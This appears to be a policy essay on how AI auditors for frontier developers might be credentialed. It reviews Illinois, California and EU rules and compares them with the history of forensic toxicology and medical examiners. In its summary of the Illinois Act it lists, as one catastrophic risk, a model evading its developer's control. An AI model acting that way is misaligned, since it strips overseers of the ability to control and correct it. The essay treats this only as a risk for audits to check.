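# How AI auditors could be credentialed and trusted: lessons from forensic medicine and toxicology

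## What AI auditors do and which laws now require them

In an AI audit, an outside party checks an AI developer's systems, practices or claims against a stated standard. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require audits of the companies that build the most powerful models, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden. From 1 January 2028 those companies must hire an independent auditor every year, but they have no recognised profession to hire from. AI auditors have no agreed training and no licence, and nobody can yet strike off an auditor who does the job badly.

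Forensic pathologists work out how people died, and forensic toxicologists look for drugs and poisons in blood and tissue. Judges and juries act on what these experts report but mostly cannot check it. The two fields, and the crime laboratories that work beside them, therefore introduced examinations for experts, inspections of laboratories, tests of methods and rules about who may testify. Much of this came only after wrong findings had sent people to prison. A regulator or investor who reads an AI audit will be in roughly the same position as a juror, relying on an expert whose work they cannot repeat, often because the evidence is confidential.

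### Testing a model, auditing a company, certifying a management system

People use the word "audit" loosely for several different jobs, and different bodies do them.

An AI evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. Someone gives the model a set of tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in software, and counts how many it completes. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this with unreleased models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, to test models before release and assess them again afterwards. Britain's AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as METR do similar work, and developers also test their own models.

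Auditing a company's practices means checking whether it did what it was supposed to do. Suppose a developer promises in its published safety policy to test, before every release, whether the model can help with biological weapons. The auditor would look for the date of the test, the names of the staff who reviewed it, and what they did about any bad result. She might do all this without prompting the model. Accounting firms and specialist assurance firms do the most similar work today. In a SOC 2 examination, for example, an accountant checks a company's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality against criteria from the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants.

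A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and reviews a company uses to run part of its business, and a certification body can certify that it meets a standard. The main international standard for AI management systems is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, had certified it under this standard. Such a certificate is evidence that the company has an orderly way of identifying and handling AI risks, but it does not measure how dangerous any particular model is.

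A company can release a dangerous model despite excellent paperwork, or a harmless one without keeping any records. Some newer products try to combine these jobs. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC, a company with its own standard for AI agents. The offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with technical testing of the agents and repeats the tests every quarter.

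### What Illinois asks of an auditor

The Illinois House passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) by 110 to 0 and the Senate passed it by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer", which is a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that meets these thresholds later has 90 days before the duty applies.

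Such a company must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Under the Act, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the Act, such as a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model evading its developer's control.

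The auditor checks compliance with this part of the Act, so the developer's own framework supplies much of the standard. Illinois lists ten topics the framework must cover. One is how the company defines the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, but the company chooses those thresholds itself. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a lax framework. The Act also calls for a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority, and a good auditor could learn a lot from that assessment.

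The rules on who may do the audit are only a few lines long. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee may not depend on the result.

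Those phrases leave a lot open. In financial auditing, "generally accepted auditing standards" means a written body of rules on planning an audit, gathering evidence and reporting. AI safety has no equivalent. An AI auditor could learn from the accountants' rules how to document a conclusion, but they would not help her decide whether a test for bioweapons assistance was any good. The competence clause, oddly, concerns the firm's experience of hiring experts. A firm could probably satisfy it through contractors, and no individual on the job needs any particular qualification.

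No outside party has to approve the auditor a developer selects. The Illinois General Assembly set up no examination for auditors, list of approved firms or state review. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a developer that skips its audit, and up to $3 million for each later violation, but the Act provides no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

The law is firmer on access. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the Act. But it may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and it may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are understandable for a company protecting trade secrets, but they could leave the auditor with few records if someone later wants to check the work.

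The final report has to cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation;
- the internal controls;
- the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest and the firm's procedures for managing such conflicts;
- the method, and the kind of information the auditor reviewed.

The lead auditor signs the audit report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, and send the copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. State officials who request the report are entitled only to a redacted copy.

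Developers may also be able to comply with Illinois law by following federal rules instead. The state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois and meets the Act's other conditions.

### California registers auditors, and Virginia studies licensing

In September 2026, California enacted two laws about AI auditors, though it does not require frontier developers to hire one.

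AB 1405 requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An earlier version of the bill would have started the scheme in 2027.

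Registration is mostly disclosure. An auditor tells the agency which California laws it audits under, what standards it applies, and which certifications or accreditations it holds, if any. It must also give the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its procedures, but only if it makes such claims. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement, which is fair, since nobody will have tested the registrants. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which suggests that the field is not yet established.

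Still, the registry provides a way to remove auditors, which Illinois lacks. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove an auditor after giving notice and a chance to correct the problem. Auditors must keep the documents behind their results for ten years, and their reports must state what they did not assess and where they lacked evidence or access. The law also sets rules on independence and requires each audit team to have the skills the job needs among its members.

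California deems a licensed accounting firm in good standing to have met the independence and competence requirements if it follows its own profession's rules when doing this kind of work. The accountants' code includes a general duty of competence, so this is less of a gap than it may seem. Still, the state relies on the accountancy profession to judge whether a firm knows enough about AI, and complaints about accountants go to the state accountancy board.

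SB 813, the companion law, creates the "independent verification organization" (IVO), an auditor that the state has designated as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply, who qualifies, and when to suspend or end a designation, but it sets no date for designating any. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, so their methods will get some review. At a minimum, the agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest, and freedom from the control of the company under assessment. It must also take advice from working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so the companies to be audited will help choose the criteria for their auditors.

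No developer has to hire an IVO. Earlier versions of the bill encouraged it by giving developers whose models held a certificate some protection if someone sued over harm. This protection was at first a defence and later a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The legislature removed it. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a standard identified under the scheme is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but does not settle it.

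The Illinois and California schemes are poorly coordinated. The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, a year before California's registry has to open. "State law" in a California statute most naturally means California law, so a firm that audits only for Illinois may never need to register with California. Virginia has so far only provided for a study of licensing, in HB 797.

### The White House accord and the European code

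The US government has asked AI companies for audits but has not required them. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). ("Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general.) *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the commitments as a four-point plan within a self-regulatory approach. The companies commit to adopting "robust internal controls", bringing in an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and setting up a board committee to review what internal and external auditors find. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the president calling the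 accord "morally binding", as well as a line in the accord suggesting that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

Desai points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter rules on qualifications. Her remedies therefore call for some caution, but the omissions are clear from the accord's text. She also says that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals like her are qualified by their background alone to assess a whole AI system. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance and evidence.

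The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific, though it concerns evaluators of models, not auditors of companies. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that may pose systemic risk, signatories agree to have qualified independent outsiders run evaluations in addition to their own. The code describes qualified evaluators as people with expertise in the risk at hand and experience of testing models, who can keep the material secure and confidential. It makes an exception for a model that is as safe as one already assessed. The drafters evidently expected that qualified evaluators might be hard to find, because the code also exempts a developer that searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. That developer must allow for the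 extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

### Person, organisation, method and independence

Suppose an auditor reports in 2028 that a developer tested for bioweapons risk, as it had promised in its framework, and that the test found no serious danger. Anyone who acts on that report is trusting the auditor, her organisation, the method behind the result, and the independence of the audit. Any one of these can fail even if the others are sound, and they need different safeguards.

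Certification is the usual safeguard for an individual's competence. It is a body's formal statement that someone is competent, typically after an examination and a period of supervised practice. Certification can also mean a statement that a product or a management system meets a standard, as with ISO/IEC 42001. Neither Illinois nor California requires an individual AI auditor to hold a certificate.

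A competent analyst can still report on the wrong blood sample if her laboratory labels its tubes carelessly. Accreditation covers the organisation. A higher body formally states that a laboratory, an audit firm or a certifying body is competent to do its work. People often confuse accreditation with certification. In Anthropic's case, Schellman certified the company's management system, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board had accredited Schellman to issue such certificates. California's designation of IVOs will resemble accreditation, with the state as the higher body.

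Neither credential shows that the method works. That requires validation, which means measuring by experiment how often a method gives the right answer and under what conditions. To validate a blood test, a toxicologist adds known amounts of a drug to clean blood, tests those samples along with some that contain no drug, and counts how often the results are correct. Validating the bioweapons test would similarly mean trying it on models whose abilities were already known. Illinois requires the auditor to describe the audit's methodology but not to show how often it gives wrong answers. Without that figure, a careful expert in a well-run firm could keep using a useless test for years.

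An auditor's independence depends on who pays for and controls its work. The Illinois rules on auditors' financial interests and on fees tied to results remove the most obvious pressures, but the developer can still choose its auditor, negotiate the fee, and hire a different firm the following year.

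## How forensic medicine and toxicology became recognised specialties

The system now used to vouch for forensic pathologists and toxicologists developed over about 160 years, usually in response to a scandal or an embarrassing trial. Large parts of the United States still lack some of it. The system began with a chemical method for detecting arsenic.

### Arsenic and the Marsh test

Arsenic was the most common poison of the early nineteenth century. Shops sold it to kill rats, it had no smell, and soup hid its mild taste. Bertomeu Sánchez, in *Managing Uncertainty in the Academy and the Courtroom* (2013), describes how little reliable evidence doctors had when they suspected it. The symptoms looked like those of ordinary illnesses, and the damage visible at autopsy varied a great deal. Chemical tests were better, but most used reagents that also reacted with other substances and failed to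 detect small amounts of arsenic. In 1818, an anonymous reviewer of John Marshall's *Remarks on Arsenic, Considered as a Poison and a Medicine* wrote that he "could not avoid blushing for our profession" over a recent murder trial in which the two medical men who had attended the dying woman gave contradictory evidence.

In October 1836 the British chemist James Marsh presented a much more sensitive test for arsenic. The analyst puts zinc and sulphuric acid in a flask, where they produce hydrogen, and then adds the suspect material. Any arsenic in it combines with the hydrogen to form arsine gas (As₂O₃ + 6 Zn + 6 H₂SO₄ → 2 AsH₃ + 6 ZnSO₄ + 3 H₂O). The gas escapes through a fine tube, and the analyst lights it at the tip. The heat splits the arsine into arsenic and hydrogen (2 AsH₃ → 2 As + 3 H₂), and the arsenic settles as a shiny spot on a cold porcelain dish held in the flame. The German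 chemist Carl Friedrich Mohr calculated that the test could detect one part of arsenic in 500,000.

The equipment was cheap and the instructions were short, but there were many ways to get a wrong answer. Too large a flame warmed the dish and evaporated the arsenic, which gave a false negative (missing arsenic that was present). Antimony left similar spots and could give a false positive (reporting arsenic that was absent), and doctors often gave antimony salts to make poisoned patients vomit. The zinc or the acid might also contain arsenic. *Poisoning by Arsenic* (1841), a journal's account of public demonstrations in Paris, describes checking for this by running the apparatus for a quarter of an hour without the sample and going on only if the porcelain stayed clean. Chemists still run such checks, which they call "blanks".

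### Four reports on Charles Lafarge

Charles Lafarge died after a short illness in early 1840. Witnesses had seen his wife Marie, aged 24, buying arsenic and stirring a white powder into his food, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Toxicology on trial*. She stood trial for murder at Tulle, in central France, where the court received four expert reports on whether his body contained arsenic.

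The local doctors who wrote the first report had used an older test. They got a yellow precipitate, which suggested arsenic. Their tube broke as they tried to turn the precipitate into metal, but they still told the court that it was arsenic. The defence lawyer wrote to Mateu Orfila, dean of the Paris Faculty of Medicine and the most famous toxicologist in France. Orfila replied that the result was inconclusive. Material normally found in bile could give the same yellow colour, as the Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine's *Arsenic, Toxicology, and the Problem of Science in the Courtroom* recounts.

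The judge then brought in a second group of experts, from Limoges, who used the Marsh test and found no arsenic. He asked the two groups to work together. By now they had used up most of the digestive tract, so they had the body exhumed and tested other organs in a makeshift laboratory near the courtroom. On 9 September they reported finding no arsenic, and the defence lawyer called for his client's release. The judge instead sent for three experts from Paris, including Orfila. They ran the Marsh test again and found arsenic, and Marie Lafarge was sentenced to life in prison.

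*Poisoning by Arsenic* attributes the earlier chemists' failure to find arsenic to a lack of skill. They were eminent men who knew the theory of the test but had little practice in it, and according to the same account, thousands of medical practitioners would have been in the same position. This explanation is plausible, and many popular histories accept it, but it assumes that Orfila was right.

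In 1838 the physician Jean-Pierre Couerbe told Orfila that he was finding arsenic in bodies exhumed from graveyards. Together they then found it in the bones of people who had not been poisoned. If healthy bodies contained this "normal arsenic", a positive Marsh test might not be evidence of poisoning. Orfila therefore tested organs such as the liver, where he said normal arsenic did not occur. He said so in court in late 1839, when Louis Mercier stood trial for poisoning his son. Bertomeu Sánchez found that a few days earlier Orfila had deposited a sealed note at the Academy of Medicine, in which he reported that a new method had yielded arsenic from the internal organs of unpoisoned bodies. Orfila still believed that certain reagents could distinguish normal arsenic from arsenic given as poison, but the judge did not hear about this uncertainty.

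He gave the Lafarge court the same assurance. A few months later the pharmacist Charles Flandin and the glassblower Ferdinand Danger announced that normal arsenic did not exist. A committee set up by the Academy of Sciences asked Orfila to repeat his experiments in front of it, and he could not. By 1841 committees of both academies had concluded that there was no evidence for normal arsenic. Orfila then had another sealed note opened, dated 3 November 1840, in which he wrote that he had been looking for arsenic in bones for a month without success. He had finished the Paris demonstrations only the day before that date, and in them he was still teaching that human bones contained arsenic. Flandin later dismissed the note as a trick to claim credit for the correction.

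Orfila argued that the affair strengthened his evidence, since any arsenic found in a body must now have come from outside. But he had repeatedly extracted arsenic from healthy bones, using reagents he believed were pure, and he never discovered why. The same unknown error could have occurred in the Lafarge tests. His best evidence came from the comparisons in his Paris demonstrations, where a poisoned dog's liver produced the spots, but a healthy dog's liver and a rotting liver from the dissecting room did not. However, he knew what he was testing each time, and watching him perform the test did not show his audience how often he got it wrong.

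The damage lasted. In his 1843 *Report on the New Test for Arsenic*, the London toxicologist Alfred Taylor blamed the "numerous mistakes" on chemists who relied on stains too small to check by any other process. Five years later he complained that defence lawyers still raised Orfila's discarded experiments in every arsenic trial. Léonard Borie, a pharmacist and one of the provincial experts in the Lafarge case, wrote that "there is no week in which the Marsh apparatus is not modified". Legally prescribed standard methods might have helped, but Carrier (2021) found in *The Making of Evident Expertise* that most nineteenth-century forensic toxicologists disliked them. They preferred tests whose results a layman could see for himself, such as a metallic spot on a plate. For decades, a court's best protection was therefore to choose a famous chemist, with no assurance that he would be careful.

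### New York replaces its coroners

In the United States, the pressure for change came from corruption and incompetence in the coroner's office. American counties had inherited the office from medieval England, where the coroner looked after the crown's interests when someone died suddenly. Most coroners in early America were elected, and they did not need to know any medicine. The National Academies' *Strengthening the U.S. Medicolegal Death Investigation System* (2025) dates the first step away from this system to 1860, when Maryland let coroners require a physician to attend an inquest. Massachusetts went further in 1877 and replaced its coroners with medical examiners, who had to be "able and discreet men, learned in the science of medicine", although any kind of medical education was enough.

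New York City kept its coroners for another forty years. According to Overton-Hennessy and Brownlee's *Charles Norris and the evolution of forensic medicine* (2026), they included undertakers, saloon keepers, estate agents and plumbers, and some took bribes from families to record a more convenient cause of death. In June 1914 the city's commissioner of accounts asked the New York Academy of Medicine, whose members had been pressing for reform for years, to help investigate. The investigation led to a scathing official report, Wallstein's *Report on special examination of the accounts and methods* of the coroner's office (1915), which counted 65 men who had been coroner since the city's boroughs merged in 1898. "Not one was thoroughly qualified by training or experience", Wallstein wrote (quoted in Ptak, 2019).

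A medical degree was not much of a safeguard either. Patrick Riordan, a coroner and physician, kept his job even though he was so drunk after a fatal train crash that officials at first could not reach him, and then he could not find the bodies.

State legislators abolished the office of coroner in April 1915 but let the sitting coroners finish their terms, so the change took effect on 1 January 1918. The new chief medical examiner had to be a physician and a pathologist (a doctor who studies disease in organs and tissue). He dealt only with the medical questions, while the district attorney and the police took over the coroners' legal and investigative duties. Candidates sat a civil service examination that required them to perform an autopsy. The new mayor, John Hylan, tried to have the candidates charged with a felony for carrying out those autopsies, and appointed Riordan instead. Riordan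 held the post for a month before state officials intervened and Hylan gave the job to Charles Norris, who had done postgraduate work in Vienna and Berlin.

Norris never had enough money for his office. He twice resigned over budget cuts, and he said he put in $2,500 a year of his own. He also had trouble getting others to act on his findings. In 1920, the bridge player Joseph Elwell died of a gunshot wound. Norris had spent years studying the powder marks that different guns leave, and he concluded that Elwell could not have shot himself. It took six weeks and a second opinion from an Army revolver expert to persuade the district attorney.

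His most important appointment was Alexander Gettler, the first forensic chemist employed by any American city. Marsh had given toxicologists a test for one poison, and Gettler and his colleagues worked out standard ways to detect many more in bodies at the morgue and to tell how much of each was enough to kill. These poisons included mercury, carbon monoxide and the contaminants in bootleg liquor. They also showed that refinery workers had died from breathing tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive. While Gettler was still in post, Time reported that the police in almost any other big city had to take a suspected poison to a medical school or a commercial laboratory.

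The office also trained specialists. In 1932 New York University put Norris in charge of a new programme in forensic medicine, the first of its kind in the country, modelled on his own education in Europe. Gettler taught too, and several of the toxicologists who studied or worked under him, known as the Gettler Boys, went on to run laboratories elsewhere.

The rest of the country was slow to follow. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Coroner vs. medical examiner*, Chicago's Cook County elected Peter Hoffman, a former grocer and railroad clerk, as coroner in 1908, and he later spent six months in jail after a corruption indictment. In 1928 the National Research Council recommended abolishing coroners everywhere and giving their medical work to trained pathologists with proper laboratories. Twelve states switched from coroners to medical examiners between 1960 and 1979, but only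 three more did so in the next twenty years.

### Two boards, then accredited laboratories

By mid-century some doctors practised forensic pathology full time, but courts outside the big cities had no easy way to tell them from other doctors. The American Board of Pathology, which already certified pathologists in general, held its first examinations in forensic pathology in New Orleans in 1959, according to *The forensic pathology specialty certifications* (1988).

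Toxicologists did not set up their own board, the American Board of Forensic Toxicology, until 1975. The board says it was founded because courts and government agencies needed to identify qualified scientists. It modelled itself on the medical boards and certified people, generally at doctoral level, who interpreted drug test results. Leo Dal Cortivo, one of its first directors, had been senior toxicologist in New York City's medical examiner's office, and Irving Sunshine, who joined in 1976, was one of the Gettler Boys. The board had certified 508 toxicologists as of April 2024. Neither board could stop a court from hearing a witness it had not certified. In Canada, for example, Charles Smith, a pathologist with no formal forensic training, gave wrong opinions that helped to convict innocent people.

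Mistakes in workplace drug testing in the 1980s showed that a certified toxicologist can still work in a bad laboratory. The two main American societies of forensic toxicologists published laboratory guidelines in 1991, and at about the same time the toxicology board received requests to develop an accreditation programme. It accredited its first laboratory, that of Maryland's chief medical examiner, in 1997. The board's volunteers later struggled to keep the programme going as demand grew for laboratories to meet the general international standard, ISO/IEC 17025. The board stopped accrediting laboratories at the end of 2022 and made an arrangement with the ANSI National Accreditation Board, which also accredited Schellman to certify AI management systems.

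| Part | Early landmark | Year | Years since the previous part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Marsh test for arsenic | 1836 | – |
| Salaried office led by a pathologist | New York's chief medical examiner | 1918 | 82 |
| Training route | New York University's programme | 1932 | 14 |
| Board examination in forensic pathology | American Board of Pathology | 1959 | 27 |
| Board for toxicologists | American Board of Forensic Toxicology | 1975 | 16 |
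| Accreditation by the toxicologists' board | Maryland's toxicology laboratory | 1997 | 22 |

The longest gap by far comes right after the method was developed. Chemists could improve a test on their own, but a permanent office needed public money and a law. In New York, politicians also had to give up control of posts they were used to handing out.

### Coroners and shortages today

These dates mark early examples, and much of the country still uses coroners. The National Academies reported that, as of 2023, 11 states had coroners in every county and another 14 had them in some. In 2018, the latest year with published figures, there were 1,630 coroners' offices and 406 medical examiners' offices. Coroners mostly serve small places, so they covered only 34.3% of the population, though that was more than 100 million people.

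In Nebraska the elected county attorney is also the coroner. Alabama requires its coroners to be at least 25, to have finished high school and to have no felony conviction. One Alabama coroner told the National Academies that about 30% of the coroners in her state are funeral directors, and that some counties cannot supply cameras or even body bags. Many coroners send bodies to forensic pathologists, but a person without medical training often decides whether the county should pay for an autopsy.

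The United States also has too few forensic pathologists. A past president of the National Association of Medical Examiners put the number of certified forensic pathologists working full time at about 800 in 2024, and said the country needed at least twice as many. Time reported roughly 750 in 2022, while the National Institute of Justice, using data up to 2017, found only 400 to 500 in full-time practice and a need for 1,100 to 1,200. The differences probably reflect definitions more than real growth, but all of these counts imply a large shortage.

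The training programmes are not closing the gap. An average of 37 forensic pathologists a year became certified over a recent decade, and surveys suggest that only about 21 of each 37 stay in the field full time. At that rate it would take nearly forty years to add another 800, even if nobody retired. The main reason seems to be pay, since most of the jobs are in government and a pathologist can earn more in a hospital or private practice. Norris's old office now has 18 medical examiners, a little more than half as many as in 2021, and has stopped autopsying people who appear to have died of drug overdoses.

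AI auditing is acquiring some of the same parts as forensic medicine and toxicology, but in a different order. Evaluators have many methods, though few have measured error rates, and the government testing institutes already employ salaried staff. The field still lacks a training route and a board, yet the first Illinois audits are due in 2028. Some of the first auditors may, like the chemists at Tulle, know the theory of their tests but have hardly ever performed them.

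## Certifying experts and accrediting laboratories

Certifying bodies should screen out experts who know the theory of a test but have rarely performed it. Many do not, because written examinations are much cheaper to run than practical ones. An accreditor may notice this weakness when it inspects the laboratory where the expert works. The forensic fields use both certification and accreditation, and several organisations now sell versions of both for AI.

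### How to build a certification scheme

The first step in certifying experts is a job analysis. The certifying body lists the tasks a competent practitioner must perform, identifies the abilities they require, and chooses entry requirements and examination questions to match. For an AI auditor, the list might include reading the raw records of a model's test runs and noticing that the developer tested an older version than the one it released. Without such a list, examiners will probably ask about whatever is easiest to mark. The Forensic Specialties Accreditation Board (2019), which sets standards for American forensic certifiers, requires a job analysis and expects certifiers to update it.

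The American Board of Forensic Toxicology currently has a junior grade of certification for analysts at the bench and two senior grades, diplomate and fellow. According to the board's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, applicants for the senior grades need a science degree with at least 32 semester hours of chemistry, and fellows need a doctorate. Applicants for both senior grades must also have worked full time in forensic toxicology for three years since graduating. Three people, including the applicant's immediate supervisor, must vouch for her competence and conduct. None of them may belong to the board of directors or the examination committee.

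The examination is three hours of multiple-choice questions, with a pass mark of 70%. A candidate who fails twice has to apply again from the start.

The board lists no practical test among its requirements, so a candidate can apparently pass without analysing a blood sample in front of an examiner. The Forensic Specialties Accreditation Board does not require one either. Its standards require the exam to have a written part and at least some questions in which candidates apply their expertise to a set of facts. A good multiple-choice question about an invented case could meet that second requirement. Other forensic certifiers do require a practical test. The International Association for Identification makes fingerprint examiners compare actual prints to earn its certificate, much as the candidates for New York's first chief medical examiner had to perform an autopsy.

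The toxicologists' approach is defensible, since an accredited laboratory must itself check that each analyst can do a test before she uses it on cases. But the certificate is then evidence of knowledge and experience, and the employer has to vouch for the analyst's skill.

New certificants sign a code of ethics and a code of professional conduct, then report their continuing education every year. The certificate lasts five years. To renew it, according to the American Board of Forensic Toxicology's *Certificant Recertification*, a toxicologist must still be practising and must have earned 50 education points, or 40 for the first renewal. An hour of online training earns a quarter of a point. Toxicologists who keep earning enough points never have to retake the examination, so someone who passed it twenty years ago may not have been formally tested since.

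A certifier must also be able to revoke certificates. The American Board of Forensic Toxicology's *General Provisions* allow suspension or revocation for "appropriate cause", with safeguards for the accused. The board also revokes the certificate of anyone who submits fewer than five education points in a year. It can easily enforce that rule by counting points, but it has no comparable way to detect careless testimony and probably has to wait for a complaint.

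A new profession must also decide how to certify its founders. The easy option is grandfathering, which means giving experienced people a certificate without examining them. The Forensic Specialties Accreditation Board forbids it for any certifier established after February 2001. Older certifiers could apply with up to half their members grandfathered, but those members then had to pass the examination within five years. AI auditing will face the same temptation, because the people best placed to write its first examination are also the ones who would most want an exemption.

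### Who checks the certifiers

Anybody can start a certifying board, so somebody needs to inspect the boards. In American forensic science, the Forensic Specialties Accreditation Board (FSAB) is mainly responsible for this. It grew out of work in the 1990s by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, whose members wanted an objective assessment of how boards issued their credentials. Participation is voluntary. Khey and Bunch, in *The Forensic Specialties Accreditation Board (FSAB)*, counted ten accredited boards in about 2024. The toxicology board has been accredited since 2006, and the FSAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2022) extended its accreditation for five years.

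Many of the rules for accredited boards are meant to stop a certifier from selling easy passes. A board may not make applicants join a professional society. Anyone who trained a candidate must wait at least two years before examining her. The board has to publish its entry requirements, a directory of the people it has certified and any exceptions it makes, so that outsiders can see what a certificate required. It may hire contractors, but it must decide for itself whom to certify. Two assessors visit the board in person, at its expense.

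These standards follow ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. Accreditors are evaluated too. In many countries they evaluate one another under an international recognition arrangement, using ISO/IEC 17011, a standard written for accreditors. The Forensic Specialties Accreditation Board's *Frequently Asked Questions* state that "there are no accreditation bodies for accreditation boards", which is therefore true only in a narrow sense. The National Commission on Forensic Science, in a document published by the Department of Justice, noted that the Board had no recognition under ISO/IEC 17011. The Board has since been working towards declaring its own conformity, which is weaker evidence than an outside evaluation.

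Candidates for director of the Forensic Specialties Accreditation Board also need a nomination from an accredited board or a sitting director, so the boards under inspection help choose their inspectors. Khey and Bunch, the organisation's president and past president, defend this "for us, by us" approach, arguing that general accreditation firms did not understand forensic work. They have a point, since an assessor who knows no toxicology can confirm that a toxicology examination exists but can't judge whether its questions are good. Still, the wider field seems to be moving towards independence. In January 2026 OSAC (2026), the US body that coordinates forensic standards, backed certification for everyone who delivers forensic services, preferably by certifiers whose accreditor belongs to the international arrangement. A board accredited only by the Forensic Specialties Accreditation Board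 would not meet that preference.

The third edition of ISO/IEC 17024, ISO's *Conformity assessment — General requirements for bodies operating certification of persons* (2026), replaced the 2012 version and adds a clause on the use of AI in certification. The clause applies to certifiers who use AI to write questions, mark answers or watch candidates over a webcam, not to certifying people to audit AI. According to ISO (2026), these certifiers are expected to validate what the AI produces, keep humans in charge and employ staff who understand the tools. Melconian's *ISO/IEC 17024:2026* (2026) reports that certifiers accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board have until 31 March 2029 to comply.

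### The American College of Forensic Examiners

In 2012 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica and the television programme Frontline reported on a certifier that lacked most of these safeguards. Robert O'Block founded what became the American College of Forensic Examiners International in Branson, Missouri, in 1992, after an organisation that certified handwriting experts rejected him as a member. By 2012 the College and its sister organisations had about 20,000 members.

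Leah Bartos, a journalism student with no forensic training, described in ProPublica's *No Forensic Background?* how she became a "Certified Forensic Consultant". She paid the certifying college $495 for an online course and $165 for compulsory membership. She watched about 90 minutes of video, then answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the college's study packets beside her. Most questions were about courtroom procedure, and some needed only common sense, such as whether a witness should cross her arms and joke with the jury. She passed, and two days later the college asked for references, a résumé and her diploma. It told her she could use the title within an hour of receiving them, and it never called the references.

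Ten years earlier, in 2002, the College had issued credentials to Zoe D. Katz, a house cat whose owner had enrolled her to show how easy it was to get them. O'Block objected that the College had certified a person who used false credentials and called himself Dr Katz, and said it had since tightened its checks. The College had also certified a man imprisoned for attempted murder, and posted his credentials to him in prison.

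The failure rate is disputed. John Bridges, a former chief executive who left after nine months, put it below 1% and said the organisation "operated like a certification mill". The College first said it kept no such figures, but later gave a pass rate of 86%. Even that figure would not show by itself how demanding the tests were, because most candidates can pass a hard test if only well-prepared people take it. Former employees' accounts of how the College wrote its examinations are more damaging. Several said that junior staff routinely put them together from textbooks on subjects they knew nothing about. One, whose background was in marketing and graphic design, said that her employers had asked her to write the test for forensic counsellors and that she had refused.

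O'Block denied running a diploma mill and said the credentials were never meant to qualify anyone as an expert in court, since only a judge can do that. But the College told customers on its website that this credential "contributes to the weight of an individual's testimony".

At least one controversial witness used a College credential in that way. Steven Hayne, a Mississippi pathologist, testified in the 1990s against Levon Brooks and Kennedy Brewer, who were convicted of murdering young girls. DNA evidence later led investigators to another man, who confessed to both killings. Asked under oath in 2010 which board certifications he held, Hayne included forensic pathology and forensic medicine. The American Board of Pathology had certified him in two other branches of pathology but not in forensic pathology. For his forensic certification, he relied on the College and on an academy of neurological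 and orthopaedic surgeons.

A court might accept such an answer because "board certified" sounds the same whichever board did the certifying. The College had a scholarly name and famous forensic scientists among its members. It also had real outside "accreditations and approvals", but many of these only recognised it as a provider of continuing education, a status that Missouri hardly regulated. Busy judges have little time to check what a title is based on. Donald Shelton, a judge in Michigan, told ProPublica that credentials are "often appealing shortcuts", and that jurors cannot tell a scientific certifier from a diploma mill.

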